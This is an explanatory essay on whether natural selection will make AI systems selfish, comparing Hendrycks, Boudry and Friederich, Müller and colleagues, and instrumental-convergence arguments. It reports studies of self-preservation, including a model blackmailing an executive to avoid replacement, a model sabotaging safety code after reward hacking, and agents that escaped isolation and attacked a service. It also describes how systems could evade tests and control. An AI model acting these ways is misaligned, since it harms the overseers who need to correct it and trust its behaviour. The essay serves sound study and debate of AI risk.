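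TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, which summarises Hendrycks's case, includes the missing condition. It says that a business that steals trade secrets or deceives regulators will probably outperform principled competitors where this is highly lucrative and hard to detect. How hard it must be to detect depends on the size of the gain. If cheating makes a firm grow 20% a year faster than honest firms, and the authorities shut down every cheating firm they find, cheating firms become more common relative to honest ones only if the authorities find fewer than one in six of them a year. The same rule applies to developers who correct copies, whose role regulators play here. Detection rates surely differ between industries, and the theory of selection does not predict them.

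The argument for self-preservation is simpler. If one AI system is easy to switch off and another is so entangled in daily operations that removing it would be disruptive, operators will switch off the easy one more often. That seems right, and much old banking software has lasted for the same reason, without any drive to survive. But fitness also depends on leaving successors. The entangled system leaves them only if developers build later versions from it, and buyers who have struggled to remove a product may insist that the next one be replaceable.

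### Competition among firms and states

The premise about competition depends on a prediction that companies will hand work to AI systems because the systems are cheaper than employees. Managers will check the results carefully at first, then less often as months pass without a mistake. Eventually, a company that keeps people in charge of important decisions will lose to one that does not. Hendrycks gives a more extreme example involving states at war. Leaders may well give weapons more autonomy if they believe that doing so carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, while refusing guarantees defeat.

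This argument is about incentives and does not come from evolutionary theory. It depends on the invented numbers and on the rivals having no agreement with each other. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could remove the pressure, and cites treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a reason for some hope.

His historical evidence is a series of famous systems. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero mastered several games by playing against itself, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Language models then acquired abilities that their makers had not anticipated. At each stage developers gained performance and gave up some transparency. This is decent evidence that developers will trade a safety property for capability, but weaker evidence that they will accept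 systems that work against them, because opaque systems don't necessarily do so.

Hendrycks's paper also contains a counterexample from aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years, under a regulator that must approve an aircraft's design before it enters service. He offers this as a model for regulating AI. It also shows that competition need not erode safety when someone controls which designs may compete.

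Hendrycks argues that nearly all industrial AI development can be interpreted as natural selection, because developers who must stay competitive choose whatever keeps them competitive. He does not classify it as artificial selection, in which a breeder chooses animals for a purpose. Boudry and Friederich object that people with foresight still make the choices and may prefer docile systems. Hendrycks's broad usage also makes the premise easy to accept but no longer indicates which traits will win. If every choice made under competition is natural selection, the term covers both a hospital's refusal to buy an unsafe system and a trader's purchase of a deceptive one.

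A further difficulty arises if AI systems begin to design their own successors, as Hendrycks expects. In biology, mutations are random with respect to what an organism needs. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, points out that AI systems would instead direct the changes in their descendants, and so leaves random mutation out of the model. Hendrycks's more exact conditions for evolution by selection require variation to persist "without developmental bias", which roughly means that copying does not push a trait in a particular direction. Deliberate design would violate this condition. Selection would still operate, but the designing system's aims would enter through the transmission term of the Price equation and could strengthen selfish traits or remove them, so a theory of selection alone would not predict the outcome.

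### Why help might not extend to people

Hendrycks expects that most of the known mechanisms by which evolution produces helpful behaviour would not lead AI systems to help people. He considers each mechanism in turn because evolution has produced so much help among animals that it might also produce AI systems that help people. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for members of their group that failed to feed, and ants work all their lives for a queen's offspring.

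Reciprocity favours helping a partner who will help in return, or helping in public to earn a reputation. It requires that the partner have something to give. People seldom cooperate with ravens, and Hendrycks expects that highly capable AI systems would find people about as useful as people find ravens. It is well established that reciprocity requires something to exchange, but the claim that people will have nothing to offer is a forecast. People might keep control of electricity, chip factories or legal permission long after AI systems had surpassed them in skill. Hendrycks suggests making AI systems depend on human wellbeing to function, though he expects that selection would eventually produce systems that escape any dependence people imposed.

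Kin selection favours helping relatives when relatedness exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit, a condition known as Hamilton's rule. Hendrycks states the inequality backwards, but his conclusion still holds. An AI system's inherited tendency to help predicts nothing about the human it would be helping, so relatedness is zero and kin selection cannot favour any costly help. His remark that people are more closely related to cows than to AI systems is irrelevant, because the rule does not depend on overall similarity.

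Competition between groups can favour members who make sacrifices for their own group, and it can also make groups vicious towards outsiders, as it does in chimpanzees. People would benefit only if mixed groups of people and AI systems outperformed groups of AI systems alone, which Hendrycks doubts. Which groups do better depends partly on skill and partly on rules. If only companies with human directors could own property, mixed groups would have an advantage regardless of the directors' skill.

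He also considers the hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover morality by reasoning. That hope requires that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people when AI systems apply them, and that a system that knew them would act on them. He doubts all three. A system convinced by utilitarianism, for example, might decide that digital minds produce more happiness from the available energy than human minds do. This part of the argument does not depend on evolution and would apply equally to a system with no competitors.

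A parent who goes hungry to feed a child may care only about the child, although the behaviour spreads the parent's genes. Selfishness in Hendrycks's technical sense is therefore compatible with kind motives. Kind behaviour can also continue where it brings no evolutionary advantage. People rescue injured birds, for example, presumably out of sympathies that evolved in dealings with other people. AI systems might likewise acquire a broad kindness while people were still useful and keep it afterwards. Selection would erode that kindness only if kind systems were copied less than others. If they left 1% fewer copies per generation, their share of the population would take about 457 generations to fall from 99% to 50%. How much that delay matters depends on how long a generation lasts.

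Hendrycks puts more hope in a coalition of AI systems that would restrain any member trying to dominate. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm described early human groups restraining would-be tyrants this way. But such a coalition would have to be able to cooperate on a large scale, and Hendrycks warns that its members could use that ability to collude against people.

### Control that selects for escape

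In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry discuss systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. They think such systems may soon emerge from current work on generative AI, agents and robots. Their main argument does not depend on a race between companies, because it concerns what happens when people try to control copying and partly fail.

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of the paper, any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help evade that control. Antibiotics, for example, kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, and pesticides do the same with insects. The stealthy agents that multiplied while developers corrected the rest were a small example of this selection.

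Selection favours escape from control most strongly when control is strict but imperfect. For example, suppose each program makes two unauthorised copies of itself and then stops. If operators delete 90% of the copies, an ordinary program leaves 0.2 surviving copies on average, while a variant they cannot detect leaves 2. Few other improvements could match that tenfold advantage. If operators delete only 5%, the undetectable variant leaves about 5% more copies than the ordinary one, and a program that copied itself 10% faster would do better.

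A variant that can escape detection spreads faster under strict control, but it is less likely to appear in the first place. With 90% deletion, an ordinary program and all its descendants attempt 2.5 copies in total, on average, before the line dies out. With 60% deletion, they attempt 10. If one copy in 1,000 happens to become undetectable, the chance of an escape is about 0.25% with 90% deletion and 1% with 60%. Below 50% deletion, the programs multiply without needing to escape.

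Medicine has examples of both outcomes. Bacteria have evolved resistance to many antibiotics, whereas vaccination eradicated smallpox before the virus evolved a way round it. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that smallpox is the only infectious disease people have eradicated after centuries of effort. (He must mean human diseases, since vaccination also eliminated rinderpest, a disease of cattle.) Smallpox was an unusually convenient target because it had no animal hosts and the virus mutated slowly. The theory guarantees that an escape variant will spread if it arises and leaves enough copies, but not that one will arise.

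Müller and colleagues give a reason to think AI systems would have a better supply of such variants than smallpox did. Bacteria can acquire resistance genes from quite different bacteria without waiting for the right mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes their argument that a language model could similarly predict which functions it needed to survive and replicate, then find code that provided them. In the example, this would raise the one-in-1,000 figure, perhaps by a lot. Nobody can infer the real figure from the behaviour of bacteria, and it will depend on the model, the code it can access and the security of the computers it runs on.

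The authors recommend that human control over AI reproduction be centralised and complete. Complete control would stop this kind of selection, but a less demanding target could also work. If operators keep each unauthorised program below an average of one surviving copy, and make escape variants hard to produce, each line will usually die out. That may not be good enough if a single failure is catastrophic, which is presumably why the authors ask for complete control.

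A safety test is also a form of imperfect control, because developers use it to decide which systems to copy. Finding the rare failures that worry Müller and colleagues by watching a system takes many runs. A developer needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000. More runs will not help if the system recognises the test. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to run cleanly during emissions tests and to pollute on the road, and Hendrycks expects that selection could favour AI systems that behave similarly. He observes that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because some people restrain themselves when they might be caught and still pass on the inclination.

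It follows from theory that selection favours whatever passes the test. Whether the systems that pass are safe or just good at passing depends on the test and on whether developers can also examine how the systems work internally. Farmers and car regulators could do this only to a limited extent with what they were selecting.

### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues think livestock are a poor guide to AI because breeding a cow to give more milk doesn't make it better at opening gates. An AI system that gets better at planning ahead, writing code and understanding people is also improving the skills it would need to evade its operator's control.

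This is hard to dispute as a claim about ability, but the institute also expects deception and escape to become more probable. A system can become more able to deceive or escape without becoming more likely to do so, just as a locksmith can open the neighbours' doors but ordinarily doesn't. No principle of evolution requires a positive inherited covariance between intelligence and willingness to escape.

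Intelligence could still weaken the breeder's position even if it didn't make AI systems less willing to be controlled. A breeder has to detect an unwanted trait to breed it out. Suppose half of all variants would resist being shut down, and a test exposes nine in ten of these resisters. If developers discard the ones it exposes, resisters fall to about 9% of the remaining variants. If better planning helps resisters pass the same test, so that it exposes only two in ten, they make up about 44%. This version of the argument seems stronger to me because it doesn't assume that clever systems want to escape.

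### Harm without superior intelligence

Müller and colleagues use rabies to show that an organism can manipulate another without being cleverer than it. The rabies virus, which has five genes and no mind, travels along the nerves to the brain, where it often makes an infected animal aggressive. The animal's saliva carries the virus at the same time, so its bite can spread the infection. They therefore dispute the common focus on human-level AI as the point at which danger begins. Evolvable AI "might pose risks long before it would evolve to that point", they write in a line that Boudry quotes in Quillette.

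Hendrycks describes a possible AI counterpart. Some people will protect a system that pleads "please don't turn me off", or one that imitates a dead relative, whether or not it feels anything. If users kept such chatbots running longer, and developers built new versions from the ones with the most loyal users, pleading could become common without any system planning to survive.

Rabies shows that something without intelligence can manipulate others harmfully. It is weak evidence of how likely such manipulation is, since most viruses do not take over their hosts' behaviour. Rabies kills tens of thousands of people a year, but it has never come close to displacing humanity, and people can vaccinate against it because the virus cannot work out what they are doing. An unintelligent AI replicator might be similarly harmful and containable.

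Müller and colleagues argue that harm would become catastrophe because AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. Unchecked growth does reach a limit quickly, since a program that doubled every month would multiply about 4,000-fold in a year. But the program might run out of poorly secured servers, which administrators can disconnect, before it competes with hospitals for electricity. The theory of selection predicts that variants able to get past that first limit would spread if they arose. Whether they would arise before people shut the servers down depends on computer security.

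## The case that human control makes AI evolution a form of breeding

Hendrycks expects selection to favour AI systems that serve themselves, and so does Müller's group. In 2025 the philosophers Boudry and Friederich published a reply to Hendrycks in *Philosophical Studies*. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that the outcome depends on who decides which variants reproduce, and that people have so far made this decision for AI. Farm animals meet the conditions too, yet thousands of years of selection have made them easier to manage.

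### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and some populations meet them more fully than others. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed comparing populations by their position in an abstract "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how faithfully offspring resemble their parents, how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than luck, and whether small changes in design usually bring small changes in fitness. Most computer viruses are a marginal case. Some spread more than others, but they copy themselves without mutating, so selection has no new variants to act on.

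Boudry and Friederich also pay particular attention to how much individuals inherit from sources other than their parents and how far intelligent agents direct the process. Bacteria, pedigree dogs and commercial language models differ on both dimensions.

| | Bacteria | Pedigree dogs | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of variation** | Random mutation and genes from other bacteria | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Mostly training and deliberate changes by engineers |
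| **Inheritance** | One parent cell, plus some genes from unrelated cells | Two parents | Earlier models, shared data and competitors' ideas |
| **Size of changes** | Mostly small | Mostly small | Anything from a small adjustment to a new design |
| **What decides who reproduces** | Survival and growth | Breeders' choices | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

Bacteria are close to the paradigm of Darwinian evolution, although genes also pass between unrelated cells, so their ancestry does not form a simple tree. Dogs inherit traits in the ordinary biological way, but people choose which dogs breed. Commercial AI models are further from the paradigm than dogs are, because engineers also choose many of the changes and have some idea of what each will do.

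Selection can be strong, and its results unsafe, even when the process is far from bacterial evolution. Breeders turned wolves into both pugs and mastiffs. Boudry and Friederich's conclusion therefore depends mostly on foresight, which they think matters more in choosing among variants than in producing them. Plant breeders, for example, sometimes use radiation to cause random mutations, but they still decide which plants to keep.

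### Docility in a ruthless market

People have bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience. Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or at least prevent them from breeding. This is selection by Lewontin's standard, and it produces the opposite of what Boudry and Friederich call selfishness. Breeders who wanted fighting dogs got aggressive ones by the same method. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using the minimal definition of natural selection to show that AI systems evolve, and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

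Fierce competition alone does not change this. In the Price equation, it increases the magnitude of the covariance between a trait and fitness, but buyers' preferences determine its sign. Suppose obedient AI systems make up 10% of a market and buyers prefer them. If this preference gives each obedient system 10% more successors than a disobedient one, obedient systems need about 46 generations to reach 90% of the market. In a more competitive market, where the same preference gives each one 50% more successors, they need about 11.

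Boudry and Friederich's historical evidence comes from aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete partly on safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, and the resulting settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Critics of nuclear power predicted that competition would make reactors more dangerous, but reactors became safer over the decades. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition need not erode safety, provided that customers, regulators and liability law reward it.

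Airline passengers have reason to demand safety because they are on the plane. A company that buys a deceptive trading agent may profit while other people bear the losses, so it would favour deceptive agents unless the law intervened. Aviation also became safer because investigators learned from accidents, which works only if the accidents are small enough to learn from.

Boudry and Friederich discuss two further differences between AI and technologies such as reactors and aircraft. A regulator can list the main ways a reactor might fail, such as loss of coolant, but AI has too many uses for a comparable list. They argue that wide use also exposes AI systems to many tests and requirements, and does not particularly favor self-preservation. Engineers also understand AI systems less well than aircraft. Boudry and Friederich accept that this matters for safety, but say it would put engineers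 back in the position of early plant and animal breeders and would not make selection blind.

### What Boudry and Friederich concede

An AI system that was already selfish, and understood how developers choose between systems, would have a reason to pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich agree, but they point out that a system must be selfish before it has a motive to hide it, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to the claim that selection alone makes AI systems selfish. It is less reassuring if training or reasoning can make a few systems slightly selfish, because developers' tests could then remove the obviously selfish systems and leave those that hide it.

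Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about the danger of AI systems reproducing without supervision, which they call "going feral", the term biologists use when domesticated animals begin breeding outside human control. If AI systems copied themselves with variation and competed for computing time and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to seek dominance and resist being switched off. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined an extreme version called Robotic Park, a walled jungle where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners reproduce. Boudry and Friederich cannot rule out that someone will set up such a contest deliberately, or that AI systems will go feral because of a mistake.

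However, feral AI systems with enough foresight could plan their own successors, and Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect this process to be blinder than human breeding. It would be less Darwinian than the evolution of bacteria, but that would not make it safer for people, because the systems would be breeding for their own goals.

### Many breeders with different aims

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry criticised the breeding argument in their *PNAS* paper of April 2026. Boudry answered in a letter to the journal, and *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* is a longer version of that letter. The three authors replied in July, and *What Does AI Want?* is Boudry's response to their reply.

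The original paper objected that the breeding argument assumes central control of copying. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A company may select for docility, but a platform that uses its model may then select for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry replies that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from countless separate decisions, many of them unconscious. He thinks breeders with different aims are less likely to converge on one dangerous type. He compares a platform that favours addictive chatbots to a tobacco company, whose products do harm because people want to make money, not because cigarettes evolved blindly.

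Boudry is right that selection by many people is still selection by people, but this is less reassuring when their choices are unconscious. Darwin placed "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best without intending to change the breed, between deliberate breeding and natural selection. Users who protected Hendrycks's pleading chatbots would be doing the same, even if none of them wanted pleading to become common. People would still control every act of copying, yet the population would acquire a trait that nobody had chosen. Human control of copying therefore rules out undesigned goals only if people also notice what they are selecting.

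Müller and his co-authors also asked who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC, its main psychoactive ingredient. Boudry thinks this adds nothing to the ordinary explanation, just as it adds nothing to say that poodle genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs. He seems right about cannabis, which has no goals. The question would be harder to dismiss for an AI system that could learn which arguments persuade the people selecting it.

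### Judging systems by their behaviour

Boudry accepts that breeders will probably have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, as Müller and colleagues argue, and that this carries some risk. But he doesn't think this makes AI different from other domesticated things, because people bred dogs for millennia without understanding genetics or embryology.

However, breeding has sometimes produced harmful traits that nobody intended. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that became poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. American breeders released the Lenape potato in 1967 because it made good crisps, then withdrew it a few years later after finding that it contained too much of a natural toxin. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated species return to the wild, treats unintended effects as a normal part of domestication. It also notes that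 domestication can leave organisms poorly equipped to live without people. The same might be true of some escaped AI systems, although many domesticated species have gone feral successfully.

Belyaev's foxes became tame, and their floppy ears were a harmless side effect. Breeding hens for egg production can have a more troubling one. A hen in a shared cage can lay more eggs than the others partly by bullying them, so a breeder who chooses the best individual layers may also be choosing bullies. In the 1980s the geneticist William Muir began keeping or rejecting whole families of hens according to how each cage performed as a group. Within a few generations, the annual death rate in the shared cages fell from 68% to about 9%.

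The hens give some support to both sides. Breeders with complete control over reproduction can still get aggressive birds if their measure of success rewards aggression. But Muir could reduce the aggression quickly by changing the measure. Similarly, a developer who scores AI agents individually on shared work might favour agents that take computing time from the others, and might fix the problem by scoring the whole team.

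But dead hens are easy to count, whereas a developer would first have to notice the problem in AI agents, which might behave differently when they recognised a test. Potatoes and hens cannot do that, so the history of breeding provides little guidance on it. Unlike early breeders, however, researchers can study a model's internal workings while it runs, and they have made some progress in interpreting them.

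### Usefulness against control

Müller and colleagues add that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes these risks worse. They don't develop the point in their short reply, but such a trade-off could arise from the time human approval takes. If an agent needs 200 steps to finish a job and a person takes a minute to approve each one, checking them all takes more than three hours. An agent that asks for approval only at the 10 riskiest steps needs just 10 minutes of checking, and most buyers would prefer it.

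These buyers would be selecting for agents that need less supervision, not for agents that resist it. The danger is indirect, because people who check agents less often have fewer chances to discover unwanted traits and so are less able to breed them out.

Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for strength for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster but have not become harder to control. Skill and resistance to control therefore need not rise together. The example is weaker evidence about agents with access to email and bank accounts, because a chess program can only choose moves, however good it gets.

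Boudry also cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment, since newer models score better on alignment tests. If the tests are sound, developers are already breeding for docility as well as performance. But high scores do not show that the tests are sound, because a model that had learned to recognise the tests and behave well only during them would also score well.

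### How near the ecosystem scenario is

In his letter, Boudry argued that his opponents overstate how close uncontrolled evolution is. One of their examples was the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to write modified versions and tests the results. They described methods like this as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. The process counts as breeding by either side's definition because, as Boudry points out, the agents reproduce largely according to their scores on two sets of programming problems that people chose.

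Müller and colleagues reply that some AI systems can copy themselves, and that this ability, although it did not evolve, makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. They also argue that a system able to deceive people could gain leverage over them and use it to acquire further abilities, including replication with heritable variation.

Boudry denies that language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth whose wings mislead predators leaves more offspring, whereas deceiving a user has no effect on a deployed model's future copies. But deception before deployment can affect which lineages continue, because if a model misleads its testers and they release it, its developers may build later models from it. Showing that this had made deception more common would still take evidence from several generations.

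Boudry is also vague about how much blind selection a drive would need to evolve. He writes of "thousands of generations" in one essay and millions of rounds in another, and gives no calculation for either. With a 10% advantage, a trait that already exists in 1 system in 10,000 can reach half the population in 97 generations. Evolving a new drive from nothing could take far longer. Whether the shorter or longer time applies depends on whether the systems start with some tendency to preserve themselves, which selection theory does not establish.

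The original paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the lineage of the virus behind COVID-19 had evolved in wild animals for an immensely long time, while people have controlled AI evolution from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood their point, which was that scientists had known the possible routes to a new animal-borne disease before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all those routes. The comparison doesn't help either side much, since they disagree about whether an AI system that learned through training to copy itself would need such a long evolutionary history.

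Boudry finds it plausible that someone will eventually release self-replicating AI, by accident or on purpose. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning permanently, and he notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But parasites usually need their hosts, and Müller and colleagues worry more about competition for resources, in which one side can do well after the other has gone. Boudry acknowledges that human hunters drove many large animals to extinction, but he replies that feral AI systems would face well-behaved AI systems as well as people. His optimism therefore depends on breeders having succeeded in making those systems behave well.

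### The precautionary principle

Müller and colleagues argue that people should act before this uncertainty is resolved. They cite the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could cause human society to collapse, Müller and colleagues conclude that the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

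Boudry objects that the principle tends to ignore the harm of doing without a technology. He blames it for opposition to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, and for opposition to nuclear power that led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He is more sympathetic to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "anti-catastrophe principle", which applies only to grave and irreversible risks. He still doubts whether machine-learning experts are the right people to judge if AI systems will have drives, and would give more weight to biologists and psychologists. Two of his three opponents are evolutionary biologists, so this is a weaker objection to them than to some others.

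The Rio wording is weaker than the rule Müller and colleagues derive from it, because it covers only cost-effective measures. Planning for the worst case can also lead to contradictory conclusions. If AI could help stop a deadly pandemic, delaying it has a terrible worst case too.

Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, which would probably have few drawbacks because few useful products need to copy themselves freely. The complete, centralised control over AI reproduction that Müller and colleagues recommend would have much greater drawbacks, since it seems incompatible with letting people download and modify models. Rana and Singh find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but think regulators will struggle to apply it until someone defines measurable thresholds for it.

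### Humans and AI as one unit

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed in 2025 that people and AI systems, which both sides in this dispute treat as separate, could become parts of a single unit on which selection acts. Their precedent is the complex cell, which began as an association between two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey explains in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) that humans and AI would have to reproduce together for this to happen, for example if every child received an AI system derived from the ones its parents had used. Selection could then favour some human–AI combinations over others. Conflict between the partners would probably decrease, because an AI system that prevented its human partner from having children would also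 end its own line. But people could lose much of their independence, and Rainey warns that they might end up in the position of the mitochondria. Hochberg considers such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening" (quoted in Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, 2025). The proposal is speculative, and shared reproduction would be hard to maintain. If AI systems could also spread from one family to another, they could prosper even when their human partners did not. Rainey expects that independently replicating AI would need policing or sanctions to keep its interests aligned with people's.

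## The case that training, reasoning and exact copying matter more than selection

Hendrycks and Boudry disagree about who selects AI systems, but both may be wrong to treat selection as the process that decides what those systems become. A single AI system could acquire undesigned goals from its training, or by working out what its job requires, even if it never had a competitor. A capable enough system could also stop its successors from evolving by copying itself exactly and suppressing its rivals.

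### Goals that follow from other goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system that plans ahead will tend to protect itself, acquire resources, improve its own abilities and keep its goals unchanged, unless its designers take steps to prevent this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He called such goals instrumental, meaning that a system pursues them as a means to something else, and said that systems with very different final goals would tend to converge on them because the same few means are useful for many ends.

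Suppose an AI system is managing a ten-year project to restore a river. It estimates that the project has an 80% chance of success if the system keeps running and a 50% chance if its operator replaces it. Avoiding replacement would raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points, so the goal of restoring the river gives the system a reason to resist by any method that would lower that chance by less than 30 points. The system doesn't need to value survival for its own sake, and the same calculation would apply if the project had a different goal.

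The calculation also shows that the system gains nothing by staying if the replacement would do the job equally well, if it can finish the job before the shutdown, or if deferring to its operator matters more to it than the river. Instrumental convergence is therefore a claim about many goals and situations, not all. It also assumes a system that already has a goal and plans how to achieve it, so it can't explain where the first goal came from.

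In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave AI models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email. Each model could learn from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. When the firm's plans also conflicted with the model's assigned goal, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, although nobody had told it to stay in operation. The scenario was contrived and left the model few other ways to achieve its goal, so the 96% is a poor guide to ordinary use.

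Another version of the experiment fits the theory less well. The researchers removed the conflict and told the model that its replacement would share its goals. A system that valued its survival only as a means to its goals would have had no reason to resist, but some models still resorted to blackmail.

One possible explanation is imitation. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warn that a model trained to continue human writing could acquire the human drive for self-preservation along with human skills. If so, the drive would still have an evolutionary origin, because natural selection gave it to the people who wrote the text, but competition between AI systems would have played no part.

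### Goals that training gets wrong

Training can also produce the initial goal that instrumental reasoning needs, and it can go wrong in two ways. In goal misspecification, the instructions or rewards fail to capture what the developers want. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the system learns a different goal that earns the same reward during training. Developers may not notice the problem until the system encounters a situation where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

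Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an example in 2022. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through levels, and rewarded it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, so it hadn't lost any skill. It had apparently learned to reach the right-hand end, and it met the test for a goal because it got there by different means as the levels changed. Moving the coin in a small fraction of the training levels made the mistake much less common.

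More recently, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where those tricks earned reward. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but also began to misbehave in ways they had never rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

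The researchers repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. So the reward alone did not determine what the model learned. A plausible explanation is that cheating against instructions strengthened the model's general tendency to work against its developers, while permitted cheating did not. The 12% figure doesn't establish that this tendency was a goal, because sabotage on a few kinds of task could also come from a set of habits.

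A system that has learned the wrong goal can then develop a drive such as self-preservation by reasoning that it would help achieve that goal. For example, a system trained to earn reward may come to want the reward itself. Bengio and colleagues cite a mathematical argument by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne that the best strategy for such a system, if feasible, is to seize control of whatever issues the reward and then protect itself so that the reward keeps coming. Self-preservation would then appear in one generation, without selection for it.

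Undirected behaviour can also appear in many agents at once. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate in July 2026, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work. Nobody had told them to cooperate. They ran side by side instead of descending from one another over generations of selection, so their behaviour must have come from their training, their tasks and what they told each other.

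### What learned goals mean for breeders

Learned goals weaken the case for breeding as well as for blind selection. Suppose a company trains every new model from scratch, and its training method produces an unwanted drive in 30% of models, whatever the parent design. Even if the company finds and discards every model with the drive, 30% of the next generation will still have it. Because the drive is not heritable, selection can't make it more or less common in later generations, and the company would have to change the training instead.

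The result is different if the company makes new models by fine-tuning old ones, because the weights may carry the drive into the new models. Learned goals then supply the variation that selection needs, and selection could increase a drive it did not create. Selection could also act one step earlier, on the rewards from which systems learn, as it does in simulations where reward functions evolve.

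### Copying without variation

Selection also needs heritable differences, and digital copying can almost eliminate them. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 16 trillion bits. If each bit had a one in a quadrillion chance of changing during copying, about 98.4% of copies would be perfect. If the operator made three copies and settled each disagreement by majority vote, an error would survive only if the same bit changed in at least two of them. The chance of any error in the whole file would then fall to about 1 in 20 quadrillion, provided the errors were independent. This is so far below the error threshold that copying mistakes would hardly matter.

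Identical copies can still behave differently, because one may run in a bank and another in a hospital. Those differences have no lasting effect if every new copy comes from the original file. They become heritable if agents keep memories, adjust their weights and pass on the results. To prevent evolution, a system would therefore have to restrict what its copies pass on, which might mean discarding much of what they learned.

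Omohundro and Bostrom also give a reason why a system might want to prevent changes to its goals. Suppose the river system could replace itself with a faster design that was indifferent to rivers. It would judge the replacement by its current goal, and by that standard a future run by the new design would look bad. It therefore has a reason to reject the design, or to check the design's goals first. Bostrom allows for exceptions. For instance, a system might change its goals to win the trust of others who could inspect them, or because it had a preference about what its goals should be.

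A system that wants to preserve its goals may not be able to. It can check a copy of itself by comparing files, but a better design would have different weights and perhaps a different architecture, so comparing files would not show whether the new system shared its goals. Human developers have the same problem with AI now. Greater intelligence might help the system solve it. Until then, the system would have to either risk a change in its goals or stay as it is, in which case it might not survive if its rivals were improving.

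### One power in control

That choice would be much easier without rivals. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom feared that free competition among advanced beings would gradually eliminate much of what people value. Beings that spent time on music, friendship or jokes would be outcompeted by beings that only worked. Uploaded minds, which run as software, might hand over one mental function after another to more efficient modules until nobody conscious was left.

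Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system, and it could allow much variety beneath that level. It could change which traits help beings reproduce without having to forbid reproduction. If single-minded workers left 1.0 successors each and music lovers left 0.9, a tax that reduced the workers' successors by a tenth would remove their advantage. Selection would continue, but the singleton would determine its direction, as a breeder does. Bostrom warned that coordination would have to be in place before the beings it was meant to restrain became too powerful.

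Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman concluded in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that an AI-run institution could probably pursue its founding values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to establish it and gave it the means to defend itself. Past regimes changed partly because their leaders died and successors reinterpreted their instructions. An AI-run institution could avoid both problems by storing a complete AI system that understood its founding values, then loading and consulting the original when a new question arose. It could also keep backups in many places, use digital error correction to preserve them, and reset any working copy whose judgements had drifted.

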